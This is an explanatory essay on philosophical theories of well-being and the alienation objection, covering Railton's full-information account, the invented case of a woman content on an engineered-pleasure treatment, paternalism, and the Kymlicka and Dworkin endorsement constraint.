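# The alienation objection to imposing objective goods on people

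## Theories of well-being and the case of a person content with engineered pleasure

The alienation objection is an argument about well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. Some philosophers hold that knowledge, achievement or the development of human capacities make a person's life better whether or not she cares about them. The objection is that such things cannot be good for someone who does not care about them at all. It goes back to a passage that the American philosopher Peter Railton published in 1986, which writers on well-being from rival schools have cited ever since. The same dispute arises outside philosophy when parents, teachers, doctors and governments push people towards things they do not want, often saying that it is for their own good.

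### Good for a person, and good in itself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the words "good for" to distinguish well-being from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good and good for the people it helps, but it may or may not be good for the donor.

In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood uses the example of a student named Korva to distinguish moral value from prudential value, or well-being. Korva loves meat but can get only the factory-farmed kind, and Heathwood stipulates that she has strong moral reasons to give it up. If she keeps eating meat, she seldom thinks about the matter and feels good about her life. If she stops, she envies her friends, sees less of them, and loses some of her health, but remains convinced that she is doing right. The meat-eating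 future is better for Korva, even though the vegetarian one is morally better.

Heathwood treats meaning and excellence the same way. Mastering the trombone or table tennis can reduce a person's well-being, however much others admire the result. An observer who thinks a life without learning or accomplishment is poor may therefore be right that it is less admirable, even if it is no worse for the person living it.

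G. E. Moore thought in 1903 that "good for" made no sense. He argued that someone who calls a pleasure good for her can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that it is good that she has it. Thomas Hurka revived the argument in 2021. The usual reply is that Moore assumed what he set out to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every judgement of value. The alienation objection works only if Moore was wrong, because it is about what theories count as good *for* a particular person, not what is simply good.

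Some things are good in themselves for a person, while others are good only as a means. Heathwood's test is to imagine someone getting the thing without its usual effects. A woman wins the lottery but loses all the money in a foolish investment. A man with no teeth keeps his six-monthly dental appointment. Someone forces a hug on a person who wants to be left alone. None of them benefits, so the usual benefit must lie in something else. Everyone in this debate agrees that knowledge and achievement are useful, since they bring income, company, safety and a good deal of pleasure. They disagree about whether knowledge and achievement have any value for a person apart from their usefulness. The hug is a small example of the alienation problem, because it does the person no good when they do not want it.

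### Four theories

In 1984, Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticises but calls "now-standard". Perfectionism, which Parfit did not list separately, deserves its own place here. Suppose a student learns how mountains form in a compulsory geology course. She did not enjoy learning it, will never use it, and does not care that she knows it. The theories differ on whether this knowledge makes her life even slightly better for her.

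Hedonists answer no, because they hold that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only displeasure bad, and the student got no pleasure. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration; John Stuart Mill added quality, so that reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of animal comfort. Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is, since eating a hamburger and playing water polo have no obvious feeling in common. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, points out that hedonism does not really defer to the individual at all, though it can look like the theory that defers most. If an ascetic shuns pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul but feels some anyway, the hedonist must say that it was good for him, whatever he thinks of it.

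Subjectivists also answer no, but for a different reason. They think things are good for a person because she favours them, and the student does not favour knowing about mountains. Favouring includes wanting, liking, enjoying and valuing; desire theories, which focus on wanting, are the most discussed version. In David Sobel's words, quoted by Fletcher, the person's desire "grounds, not merely tracks" the truth about what is good for her. But present desires are a poor guide. An angry boy with a gun to his head may want, just then, to pull the trigger. A monk raised in the monastery may choose to stay only because he has no idea what a gardener's life is like. Many subjectivists therefore ask what a person would want if she were fully informed, and by that test knowing about mountains could be good for the student. They must then accept whatever the informed person would want. John Rawls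 imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. The informed-desire theory implies that a life spent counting grass is best for her.

An objective-list theorist can answer yes. Objective-list theories hold that several things are good for people and that no one's attitudes make them so. William Frankena's long preliminary list from 1973, which Heathwood reprints, includes life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, adventure and a good reputation. Fletcher's much shorter list consists of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He omits knowledge, suspecting that when it seems to benefit someone, the benefit really comes from succeeding in her inquiries or exercising an intellectual virtue. So even list theorists disagree about the geology student. They also need not explain why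 items belong on their lists. Critics find this arbitrary, but Fletcher replies that hedonists and desire theorists cannot explain their starting points either. The more common complaint is that list theorists are elitist because they tell people that things they neither want nor enjoy are good for them.

Perfectionists answer yes and can explain why. Gilabert's *Perfectionism and Dignity* sets out the traditional view that human nature determines what a good life is for a human being. That nature includes a set of capacities, and exercising and developing them is good for the person who has them. Reason is one such capacity, and the student has developed hers a little. This explanation is only as good as its account of human nature, and critics doubt that any account both explains something and gives believable results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and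 Political Philosophy* (2007) also applies the word "perfectionism" to some theories that don't mention human nature, and to theories of an excellent life, which may demand that a person sacrifice her own well-being. A political doctrine has the same name. Here perfectionism means a claim about well-being, because it conflicts with the alienation objection only in that sense.

### Engineered pleasure and paternalism

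Engineered pleasure is lasting, intense enjoyment that comes from drugs, brain stimulation, genetic change or similar means rather than from a person's activities. David Pearce's manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* proposes it for everyone. Pearce wants to use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering and replace it with a motivational system built on "heritable gradients of bliss".

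Technology is still a long way from this, but it can already change mood directly. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man with electrodes in his brain to treat Parkinson's disease. When clinicians switched on one more contact on the left side, he felt ecstatic at once. His score on a mood scale, where higher numbers mean lower mood, fell from 43 to −4, then rose to 46 when they restored the old settings. He also paced the room, squatted in a corner and grabbed an examiner by the leg, and he had earlier spoken of doing things he both wanted and did not want to do. The clinicians were treating a distressing side effect rather than trying to offer him a better life.

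Ultrasound focused on particular brain regions is gentler, and its effects are short-lived. *Using Low-Intensity Focused Ultrasound to Treat Depression and Anxiety Disorders* reviews a 2019 experiment in which thirty seconds of ultrasound improved healthy volunteers' mood twenty and thirty minutes later. *Depression in neurodegenerative disease* describes a trial with 19 participants in which ultrasound eased depression after a day but not after a week.

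Paternalism is, roughly, interfering with people for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it by three conditions: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the person interfering does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition that also includes meddling with someone's decision-making in a way that is contrary or merely indifferent to her values.

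A weak paternalist will override a person's choice of means but not her ends, so he may make her wear a seat belt if she prefers safety to convenience. A strong paternalist will override her ends too, and will make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if she knows the risk and prefers the wind in her hair. Paternalists also differ over voluntariness. A soft paternalist stops a man at a damaged bridge only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, while a hard paternalist may stop him even if he does.

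### Mara

Mara, an invented person, has a safe and reversible treatment that keeps her very happy. She understands how it works and what she gives up by having it, and she holds no false beliefs about her life. Knowledge and achievement do not matter to her, though she neither dislikes them nor finds them too hard. She is content and would like to go on as she is.

Each of these details removes an easy reason for thinking she is badly off. The treatment is safe, so she does not share the Parkinson's patient's distress, and it is reversible, so she can give it up. Unlike the monk, she knows her alternatives. She also differs from the addict in Parfit's example, who takes a drug every morning to avoid suffering but gets no pleasure from it.

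Mara's true beliefs matter most, because they separate her from the best-known case in this area, Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine gives its user whatever experiences she would most value, such as writing a great novel, while she floats in a tank and believes it is all real. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, found that 76.9 per cent of the philosophers who answered the question would not enter the machine and 13.3 per cent would. We can infer little about Mara from this result, because some of those who refused may have been refusing the illusion, and she has none. Her life lacks only the knowledge and achievement that she does not care about.

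We can compare two lives she might lead. In life A she continues the treatment unchanged. In life B she receives less of it, studies, and does demanding work well. She intends to finish each task, so her successes are real, but she remains as indifferent as before to having learned or accomplished anything. The scale below is made up.

| | Pleasure | Knowledge | Achievement | Hedonist's total | Simple list total |
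|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Life B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |

The hedonist counts only pleasure and prefers A by 9 to 6. A list theorist who weights all three goods equally and adds them up prefers B by 16 to 11. A subjectivist also prefers A if Mara favours only pleasure, unless she would favour something else if she were better informed. A perfectionist who thought pleasure involved no development of human capacities would leave out the first column and prefer B by 10 to 2.

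The numbers only illustrate structure, since nobody has a unit for measuring knowledge against pleasure, and the list theorist's verdict depends on their relative weight. Let *w* be the worth of one point of knowledge or achievement, counted in points of pleasure. Life A then scores 9 + 2*w* and life B scores 6 + 10*w*, so B scores higher only if *w* is greater than 3/8. On the simple list *w* is 1, and on hedonism it is 0. Fletcher deliberately leaves the relative importance of the listed goods open, so two people could accept the same list and still disagree about Mara. The scores would change again on a hybrid theory, where a good may count in full only if the person welcomes it.

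The alienation objection is that nothing can be good in itself for a person if it does not and could not engage her. On this view, life B should not get extra points for knowledge and achievements that do not engage Mara. A theory that counts them as making her life better alienates her from her own good, and so must be mistaken about what that good is.

Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, illustrates the appeal of this with Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless to her, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. It seems absurd to insist that all three are nonetheless good in themselves for her. Mara is a harder case because nothing in life B degrades or torments her, and a list theorist can reasonably say that intuitions about Ann are partly intuitions about misery. A great deal also depends on "could not". Mara's present indifference does not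 show that knowledge could never engage her, and the case leaves open whether she was always indifferent or the treatment made her so.

People who argue about cases like Mara's tend to confuse whether life B is better for her with whether anyone may press it on her, for example by withdrawing the treatment or making it hard to get. Even if life B is better for her, that does not settle whether others may impose it. Fletcher remarks that it "obviously does not follow" from something's being good for you that others may foist it on you, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one could consistently combine a highly élitist view of well-being with a strict ban on paternalism.

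Whether paternalism toward Mara is justified does depend on which life is better for her. A paternalist acts for the sake of the person he interferes with, so if life B is no better for Mara, he has no paternalistic reason to interfere. Someone might still want her off the treatment because her children need her attention or her town is short of nurses, but those reasons concern other people and would have to be defended without appeal to her good. If life B is better for her, the paternalist has a reason to interfere but still needs a permission, and one of the most demanding kind. Mara has made no mistake about the facts and chooses freely, so only someone who is both a strong and a hard paternalist could justify overriding her.

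He would also face a practical difficulty. Many of the goods perfectionists care about require self-direction, so no one can simply compel another person to develop her capacities or take part in a valuable relationship. The scores for life B apply only if Mara actually does the studying and the work, and taking away her treatment would guarantee only that she loses the pleasure.

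## Railton's requirement and the fully informed adviser, 1986

Railton's sentences on alienation are a small part of *Facts and Values* (1986), in which he asks whether philosophers are right to treat facts and values as separate realms. One argument he examines is internalism, roughly the idea that a judgement about what someone ought to do or value must be able to move that person. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, reprints the passage on alienation alongside a much less guarded version by Ben Bradley, who asks how something could be good for him if he didn't care about it.

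### The passage, clause by clause

Railton begins by asking whether all normative judgements must find "an internal resonance in those to whom they are applied", and he is not convinced that they must. His other well-known paper of the same year, *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986), helps to explain why. It borrows David Hume's "sensible knave", a man who lies and steals whenever it benefits him. The knave can agree that his attitude is unjust, ask why that should matter to him, and still understand what "unjust" means. Moral criticism can therefore be correct even if the person criticised does not care about it. If someone tells Mara, the contented woman on the mood treatment, that she owes her neighbours some work, her indifference does not show that the claim is wrong.

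Railton accepts the requirement only for what is "intrinsically valuable for a person", so it does not cover things that are good merely as means. If a little knowledge would keep Mara safe, it is good for her as a means, whether or not it appeals to her.

Railton says that anything with this kind of value must have "a connection with" what the person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive". This is a weak requirement, since the attraction may be faint and she may be drawn more strongly to something else. It also leaves open whether the attraction explains the value or the value explains the attraction. A subjectivist will say that knowledge is good for someone because it would attract her. A list theorist could reply that knowledge would attract any clear-headed person because it is good, and he would also meet the requirement. But he would have to show that everyone for whom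 knowledge is supposed to be good would feel some attraction to it, which is a risky claim about human psychology.

Railton's biggest concession is the condition "at least if he were rational and aware". It means that a person's present indifference to something doesn't prove that it isn't good for them. A monk who has no idea what a gardener's life is like may feel no pull towards gardening, yet gardening could still be good for him. Alwood therefore reads Railton's resonance as a kind of desire in idealised conditions. Others have since recast the requirement as one about feeling, but Railton's wording doesn't require a person to currently feel anything about what is good for them.

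Railton ends by calling a view of someone's good "intolerably alienated" if it allows that the person might have no such connection to it at all. One way of engaging the person is enough to meet the requirement. Railton gives little argument for it. He says that it seems to him to capture something important in the concept of intrinsic value, and he relies on the reader to find the alternative intolerable, so a list theorist who doesn't find it intolerable has no separate premise to reject.

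### What a fully informed self would want

The requirement is only a necessary condition. Railton also has a positive account of what a person's good consists in, which Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reaches by correcting simpler accounts. Counting only what a person would want if she were fully informed excludes desires that rest on ignorance. But she would also need information about the alternatives, the intelligence to understand it, and perhaps some experience of the lives in question. These changes would make her very different from her actual self. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. That self's desire to work on hard problems is little evidence of what would make the labourer's life go well.

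Railton's solution is to ask the informed self for advice. Call the actual person A, and call A+ the same person with full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination, and no errors of reasoning about means and ends. Then:

*X is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want X, or to pursue it.*

The wish is second-order, a wish about what to want, because A and A+ need different things. Railton's example is information. A+ presumably wants no more of it for herself, since she already has it all, but she may well wish that she would want to learn more if she were back in A's position. If we looked only at what A+ wants for herself, we would have to conclude that learning does nothing for anyone.

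Railton's main example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids, so on Railton's account they are good for Lonnie.

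Railton holds that facts about a person and his situation, rather than his adviser's wishes, make things good for him. He calls these facts the "reduction basis". In Lonnie's case, they include the state of his body, his tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, and the drinks he can get. These facts make it true that Lonnie should drink clear liquids, and they also explain what his adviser would wish for him. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. If an ideally informed physicist puts the probability of some rate of decay at one fifth, the physical facts explain her estimate, not the other way around.

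On this account, a person's good therefore depends on her own make-up, but she can't make something good for her just by saying that it is. People with different make-ups may have different goods. Something is good in itself for a person if it is in her interest without reference to any further interest of hers. In Mara's case, the question is whether knowledge meets that condition.

### Mara's adviser

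Mara has no false beliefs about her life, and she knows what she gives up by having the treatment. Her adviser, Mara-Plus, would also have a vivid grasp of what it is like to work on a problem for months and then solve it, and of how a person with Mara's constitution would respond, on the treatment and off it.

Suppose that Mara-Plus, seeing all this, would want Mara to want knowledge for its own sake. Then knowledge is good for Mara now, even though she doesn't care about it now. Her contentment does not rule this out, because Mara-Plus takes it into account and may still decide that some of the pleasure is worth giving up. Railton's requirement therefore does not protect contented people from being told that they are missing something. The earlier comparison of lives A and B depended on how much knowledge and achievement are worth relative to pleasure. On Railton's account, their relative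 worth depends on what Mara is like, not on a general list.

In life B, Mara learns a great deal but never comes to care about any of it. Mara-Plus might wish her to want knowledge and have it, but see little point in her having knowledge she doesn't want. That wish would favour a life in which Mara's tastes changed, and would support life B only weakly.

Now suppose that Mara-Plus keeps the engineered tastes. Railton's procedure adds information and removes mistakes, but it does not replace what a person fundamentally cares about. If the treatment works directly on Mara's motives, without going through her beliefs, there may be no mistake to remove. Mara-Plus would understand discovery perfectly and be as indifferent to it as Mara is. She would then endorse the treatment, and knowledge would not be good in itself for Mara.

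Mara's ability to acquire other tastes doesn't show that she would be better off with them, so it may not help Railton avoid this problem. He does include that ability in the reduction basis, and Mara's treatment is reversible, but she could presumably also learn to love counting blades of grass. Mara-Plus has to prefer some possible tastes to others, and she must judge them by her own tastes, which may be the ones the treatment produced.

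Two of Railton's footnotes suggest that he would accept the result. In one, he ties what is good for a person at a given time to the facts about her at that time. In the other, he says that past choices can shape a person's interests by changing her, much as they can change her weight. Together they imply that a treatment that went deep enough would change what is good for Mara rather than cut her off from something still good for her. Knowledge might have been good for her before the treatment and not afterwards. To a perfectionist, this seems to remove a loss by removing the person's ability to feel it. Railton thinks that some people may be made in such a way that "not-very-appetizing things" are essential to their flourishing. He would rather call such ends immoral or philistine than say they could never be good for anyone.

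It is also hard to find out what Mara-Plus would want, and the treatment makes it harder. Railton thinks that people are ordinarily better judges of their own interests than outsiders are, because they learn by trial and error. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels awful. He then happens to buy some 7-Up, feels better, and over several trips comes to want clear drinks when he is ill. An undergraduate who takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy may discover in a similar way that philosophy suits him better. But this kind of learning works only for interests whose frustration leads, at least indirectly, to results the person finds unsatisfactory. Mara feels very happy whatever she does, so if she had an unmet interest in knowledge, she wouldn't learn of it from her experience. Her contentment is therefore much weaker evidence about her good than an untreated person's would be. This doesn't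 make an official or a worried relative a better judge, because they don't know what Mara-Plus would want either.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Several philosophers have argued that Mara-Plus is impossible. David Velleman criticised Richard Brandt's related definition of "good" in 1988, and Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach unworkable. Don Loeb and Connie Rosati published their own criticisms in 1995. According to Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, none of them could see how to give one person a perfect forecast of all the lives she might lead. His example is a first kiss. To compare all of Mara's possible first kisses, an adviser must know what each would be like, but after the first few she can no longer experience one as somebody who has never kissed anyone.

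Rosati's argument is about character, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article by contrasting lives with ice cream. A person can try liquorice and then peach without becoming someone else in between. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness each require a certain sort of person, and choosing between them means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left with which to prefer either. The two lives open to Mara are similar, since Mara-Plus must be bothered by not knowing things to appreciate the scholar's life from the inside, but must not be bothered by it to appreciate the treated life in the same way.

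Perhaps the adviser could live the lives one at a time. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate on the forum LessWrong, separates two versions of this idea that Sobel considered. A serial adviser remembers each life as she goes on to the next, so she doesn't experience the later ones as someone living only once would. An amnesiac adviser forgets each life before starting another. Her experiences are fresh, but she may give conflicting verdicts at different points, and someone has to combine them.

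Railton anticipated part of this problem. In *Moral Realism* he asks whether A+'s desires are definite enough for the account to work, and he suggests building her up gradually. We can often say how someone's desires would change if she learned one more fact. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would stop wanting to act on his craving. Enough of these small changes might take us to A+. This works only if the order of the changes makes no difference to the result, which Railton himself calls "a big 'if'". The order does make a difference in the case of the first kiss, and it may in Mara's case too. An adviser who had loved research before sampling the treatment might find the treated life flat, while one who began with the treatment might wonder why anybody puts up with the frustration.

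One reply is to require the adviser to know less. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options, not to those that require only what she is capable of knowing. According to Gwern, however, Loeb argued that limiting the information to the science of the person's own day goes too far, because it makes her good implausibly relative to when she lives. Norlin's limit avoids this problem, but it raises a difficult question about Mara, because what she is capable of appreciating may depend on whether she is on the treatment when we ask.

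Railton could also accept less definite answers. He already allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, so several lives could tie for best. A commenter on Gwern's summary suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives are incomparable. I think this reply is better than it may look, because a theory of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives, any more than a definition of baldness must classify every head. But if lives A and B are incomparable for Mara, nobody can tell her that B would be better for her, and she can't claim that A is better either.

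The most radical reply is to drop the adviser. On Railton's view, the reduction basis explains what is good for a person, and he hopes that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs might one day make it unnecessary to mention A+. If so, an incoherent Mara-Plus would be a flaw only in how the view is presented. But Railton identifies the basis through the adviser, as the facts that A+ would draw on in deciding what to want. Without the adviser, he needs another way to say which of the countless facts about Mara bear on her good, and a perfectionist will propose the facts about human capacities.

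### Whether the adviser's wishes should matter to the person

Rosati's other argument is that even a coherent adviser might be a stranger to the person she advises, which applies the alienation objection to Railton's own account. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her adviser must be able to empathise. But if the person herself lacks empathy, she may care no more about her adviser's wishes than a chocolate-hater cares what an imaginary chocolate-lover would order. Rosati later developed her own constraint from the idea that a person's good must connect with what she is able to care about.

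She was not sure how much her argument proved. As Shemmer reports, she allowed that an informed standpoint could have authority if it addressed the concerns that made us look for a wider view. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends Railton's side by counting a person's ideals among her motives. Someone who wishes she were more curious already has a reason to listen to a more curious adviser. This is plausible for many people, but Mara has no such ideal.

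Shemmer raises a different worry, which concerns what the adviser is trying to do. John may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, but that doesn't make sweeping good for the neighbour. Likewise, an adviser who wanted leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self might just be perverse. We naturally assume that she is benevolent, but adding this to the account makes it circular, because being benevolent to someone means wanting to promote her well-being, which is what the account was supposed to define.

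Railton has an answer to this in *Moral Realism*, where A+ considers what she would want to want *if she were to find herself in A's place*, rather than viewing A as one neighbour views another. Ordinary concern for one's own future might then replace benevolence, without any mention of well-being. It probably can't replace it entirely, because people also want things for other people's sake. Mara-Plus might want Mara to give up the treatment to nurse the sick. As Sobel notes, defenders of informed desires usually exclude some of them so that self-sacrifice remains possible, and it has proved difficult to say which.

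Shemmer gives the adviser a more modest role. She concludes that what an adviser may reasonably want a person to want depends on what the adviser could reliably convey to that person. An adviser who underwent a religious conversion that the evidence permitted but did not require could not expect her unconverted self to follow. Shemmer thinks the result falls short of our ordinary notion of well-being, and Mara's case suggests why. Mara-Plus can tell Mara many facts about learning, but Mara already knows most of them. If the felt appeal of discovery changed Mara-Plus's mind, she may have no way to convey it, and her advice would fail the test even if knowledge would have transformed Mara's life.

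David Enoch asked in 2005 why subjectivists should idealise at all. If I want to know the time, I have good reason to check my watch's battery, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, improving the watch would be pointless. Similarly, improving someone's desires makes sense if they are a way of detecting what is good for her. If her desires create her good, Enoch argues, the subjectivist has no good reason to correct them, and does so only because her actual desires have embarrassing implications. He applied this directly to Railton, arguing that the intuition that my good must suit or engage me concerns me as I actually am, so a link to my ideal adviser does not satisfy it.

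Sobel replies that the subjectivist does have something to detect, namely what the options would really be like. A careful taster cleans her palate between ice creams so that her preference will respond to the flavours and not to a taste left in her mouth, and nobody thinks this presupposes a correct favourite flavour. In the same way, a desire based on a false picture of a marriage is not quite a desire for that marriage. As for alienation, Sobel thinks it would be odd to feel alienated from a good merely because one hadn't known one would like it. If someone has never wanted pineapple but would love it if he tried it, that is enough to connect him to it. Enoch was not persuaded, and continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

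I think Sobel is right about pineapple. Enoch's alternative would make every uninformed whim authoritative, and few people feel that a good restaurant recommendation threatens their identity. But the pineapple case is easy because the eater enjoys it immediately, with his existing tastes. Mara would not respond that way to knowledge while the treatment lasted. If her tastes have to change before knowledge can attract her, an accurate forecast of learning does not by itself explain why her adviser should favour the changed tastes over her present ones. So Sobel's defence of idealising works best for people who would welcome a good on trying it, whereas the worry about alienation mainly concerns people who would not.

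A more recent criticism concerns the same gap. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes David, who is miserable in a foreign country and about to turn on the radio, where there is only dull news. Unknown to him, there is a music festival near his flat. Assume that listening to music is good in itself for David, so that his informed self would want him to want to go. How could we tell? Zhuang sees three possibilities, all bad for Railton:

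- If we cannot tell, the account rests on unexplained facts about what David favours, and threatens to become circular.
- If we can tell because David is already a music fan, his good depends on his present state of mind, and is not the independent fact that Railton promised.
- If we can tell because David *would* become a fan once informed, that gives the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, no reason to go.

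Railton can answer the charge of circularity by separating what is true from what we can find out, just as uranium had a rate of decay before anyone could measure it. Zhuang anticipates this and insists that some personal desire ultimately remains unexplained, but a desire can be a natural fact about David even if nobody has explained it yet. The complaint about independence seems to misread Railton, who wanted facts that hold whatever we *think* about them. Facts about David's psychology can meet that standard, and Railton says outright that value is relational and exists only because people do.

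The last possibility is the serious one because it raises the alienation objection again, this time against a good that only an informed David would want. Railton replies that people sometimes wonder whether what they want is really good for them, usually because they suspect that they know too little or have been carried away. Someone with such doubts would generally be reassured to learn that her fully informed self would want her to want what she wants, and troubled to learn the opposite. Railton admits that logic may not require this reaction and that it might be "merely psychological", but he thinks a naturalistic theory of value should start from such facts. That is a good answer for David, who is miserable and has reason to wonder what he is missing. Mara has no such doubts, and if she were told what Mara-Plus wanted for her, she might ask, like Hume's knave, why she should care.

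## Can a good forced on someone benefit her? The endorsement constraint, 1989 to 2003

On Railton's account, a relative who makes Mara study against her will can claim to be acting on the wishes of Mara-Plus, her fully informed self. Around 1990 two political philosophers defended a stricter condition that would rule out this excuse. They held that a person's actual convictions about value matter, and that nobody can benefit her by forcing a good on her if she doesn't believe in it.

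Will Kymlicka used the endorsement constraint to defend state neutrality, the doctrine that a government should not favour one view of the good life over another. In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), he replied that critics who called the liberal state biased towards individualistic ways of life had misread liberal theory. He thought that other people can't improve someone's life by running it on values she doesn't accept, because a life gets better only when the person leads it "from the inside". *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) treats his wording as the canonical statement of the constraint. Kymlicka concluded that a policy of bypassing or overriding people's beliefs about value is self-defeating.

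This is a stronger claim than that people have a right to be left alone. Someone who thinks the state may not force a man to attend concerts can still admit that the concerts would do him good. Kymlicka would say that if the man sees no value in music, the concerts do him no good, so the state has failed to benefit him as it intended.

### Dworkin's argument

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for the constraint at length, first in "Foundations of Liberal Equality" (1990) and then in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). He begins by distinguishing a person's volitional interests, which lie in getting what she in fact wants, from her critical interests, which lie in having what she *should* want, so that her life would be worse if she had never wanted it. Dworkin wants to sail well, but doesn't think his life would have been worse if sailing had never appealed to him. He also wants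 to be close to his children, and thinks anyone who didn't want that would be missing something. Mara's treatment serves her volitional interests very well, so a list theorist who worries about her is worried about her critical interests.

Paternalists can aim at either volitional or critical interests. A law that makes drivers wear seat belts serves a volitional interest, since nearly all of them want to stay alive. A critical paternalist makes people give up the life they think good for one he thinks better. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (1994) questions this distinction. A ban on unsafe ski runs seems to serve a volitional interest, because skiers want to enjoy themselves without being killed. But people who are looking for the best way of life presumably want a good one, so by the same reasoning a ban on immoral ways of life would serve a volitional interest too. Dworkin could reply that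 the skier can see that the ban serves one of his own aims, whereas a man whose way of life the state has outlawed usually can't.

On the additive view, the parts of a life have value whether or not the person endorses them, and her endorsement adds more. On the constitutive view, which Dworkin accepts, no part of a life adds to its value in itself unless the person endorses it. His example is a misanthrope who thinks other people's love for him is worthless. On the additive view, their love makes his life somewhat better and would do more if he valued it, while on the constitutive view it doesn't make his life better.

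The constitutive and additive views can rank Mara's two lives in opposite orders. On the invented scale from earlier, life A (the treatment) contains 9 points of pleasure and 1 each of knowledge and achievement, and life B (less treatment, more study) contains 6, 5 and 5. If Mara endorses only pleasure, A is worth 9 and B is worth 6 on the constitutive view. On the additive view, A is worth 11 and B is worth 16 before counting her endorsement, so B stays ahead unless her endorsement adds a great deal to the value of A's extra pleasure.

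Dworkin supports the constitutive view with what he calls the challenge model. As Clayton explains in *Liberal Equality and Ethics* (2002), living well on this model means responding in the right way to the right challenge, so a life is a kind of performance and the motives behind it matter. A person has ethical integrity when she lives out of a conviction that her life is appropriate in its central features and that no other life open to her would plainly be better. Dworkin makes ethical integrity a condition of living well, so someone who identifies with a different life from the one she leads gets no benefit from her activities, however good she is at them.

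Playing the piano well can improve the life of someone who accepts its value, but being a couch potato may not improve anyone's life, even if he is convinced of its value. Dworkin therefore holds a hybrid theory, on which an activity benefits someone only if it is worthwhile and he endorses it. This makes critical paternalism self-defeating, because the paternalist can force someone into a worthwhile activity but can't force him to endorse it, and without his endorsement the activity adds nothing to his life.

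This reasoning doesn't rule out all subsidies. Clayton imagines a humanist government that subsidises secular pursuits because it thinks religious lives rest on false beliefs. It forces no believer to do anything and leaves every way of life available, changing only the prices. One might object that citizens who follow the subsidies can't take full credit for working out what is valuable, which Dworkin regards as the most important part of the challenge. But private donors also pay to promote the ways of life they admire, and Dworkin's liberals allow this. A stipend for studying would therefore be compatible with Mara's integrity, as long as it wasn't so large that it stopped her thinking.

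### Approval after the fact

Dworkin allows some use of force for someone's critical good. He describes a child whose parents make him take piano lessons and who later accepts that the lessons made his life better. Dworkin counts this endorsement even though it comes after the lessons.

A paternalist could exploit this concession by manufacturing the approval, so Dworkin requires it to be genuine. According to Clayton, a change of conviction counts only if the person reaches it by reflecting on and appreciating how different ways of life compare. Dworkin excludes conversions caused by hypnosis, brainwashing or fright. He also excludes conversions caused by threats of punishment, even sincere ones, because threats damage the judgement that endorsement is supposed to express.

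*Liberalism and Paternalism* calls these limits arbitrary. People hold many of their convictions without much reflection, and the law inevitably helps to shape them. If approval counted only when it came from careful comparison, much ordinary approval would be ruled out along with approval produced by brainwashing. The limits are easier to defend if they depend on how an influence affects a person's ability to judge. Hearing a great pianist helps a child judge whether practice is worthwhile, while fear of a beating makes him less able to do so. But Dworkin's test gives no clear answer about the many influences in between, such as a parent's evident disappointment.

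### Believing in something and caring about it

To endorse something is to be convinced that it has value. Railton's requirement concerns whether a person would find the thing attractive, and people often have the conviction without the attraction, or the reverse. Sládeček (2021), in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, describes adults who think Shakespeare is important and are glad that schools teach him, but don't want to spend their own time on him. Others approve of public money for historic buildings they will never visit. A puritan, by contrast, may love dancing but be convinced that it is worthless.

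For Dworkin, the conviction must also be about the person's own life. The adults in Sládeček's example think the plays are valuable, but not that the plays benefit *them*. Suppose a good argument convinced Mara that knowledge made her own life better, and she still felt nothing. She would satisfy Dworkin's constraint but be as cut off from her supposed good as before. Her endorsement wouldn't reassure someone who objects to this, because his worry is about resonance.

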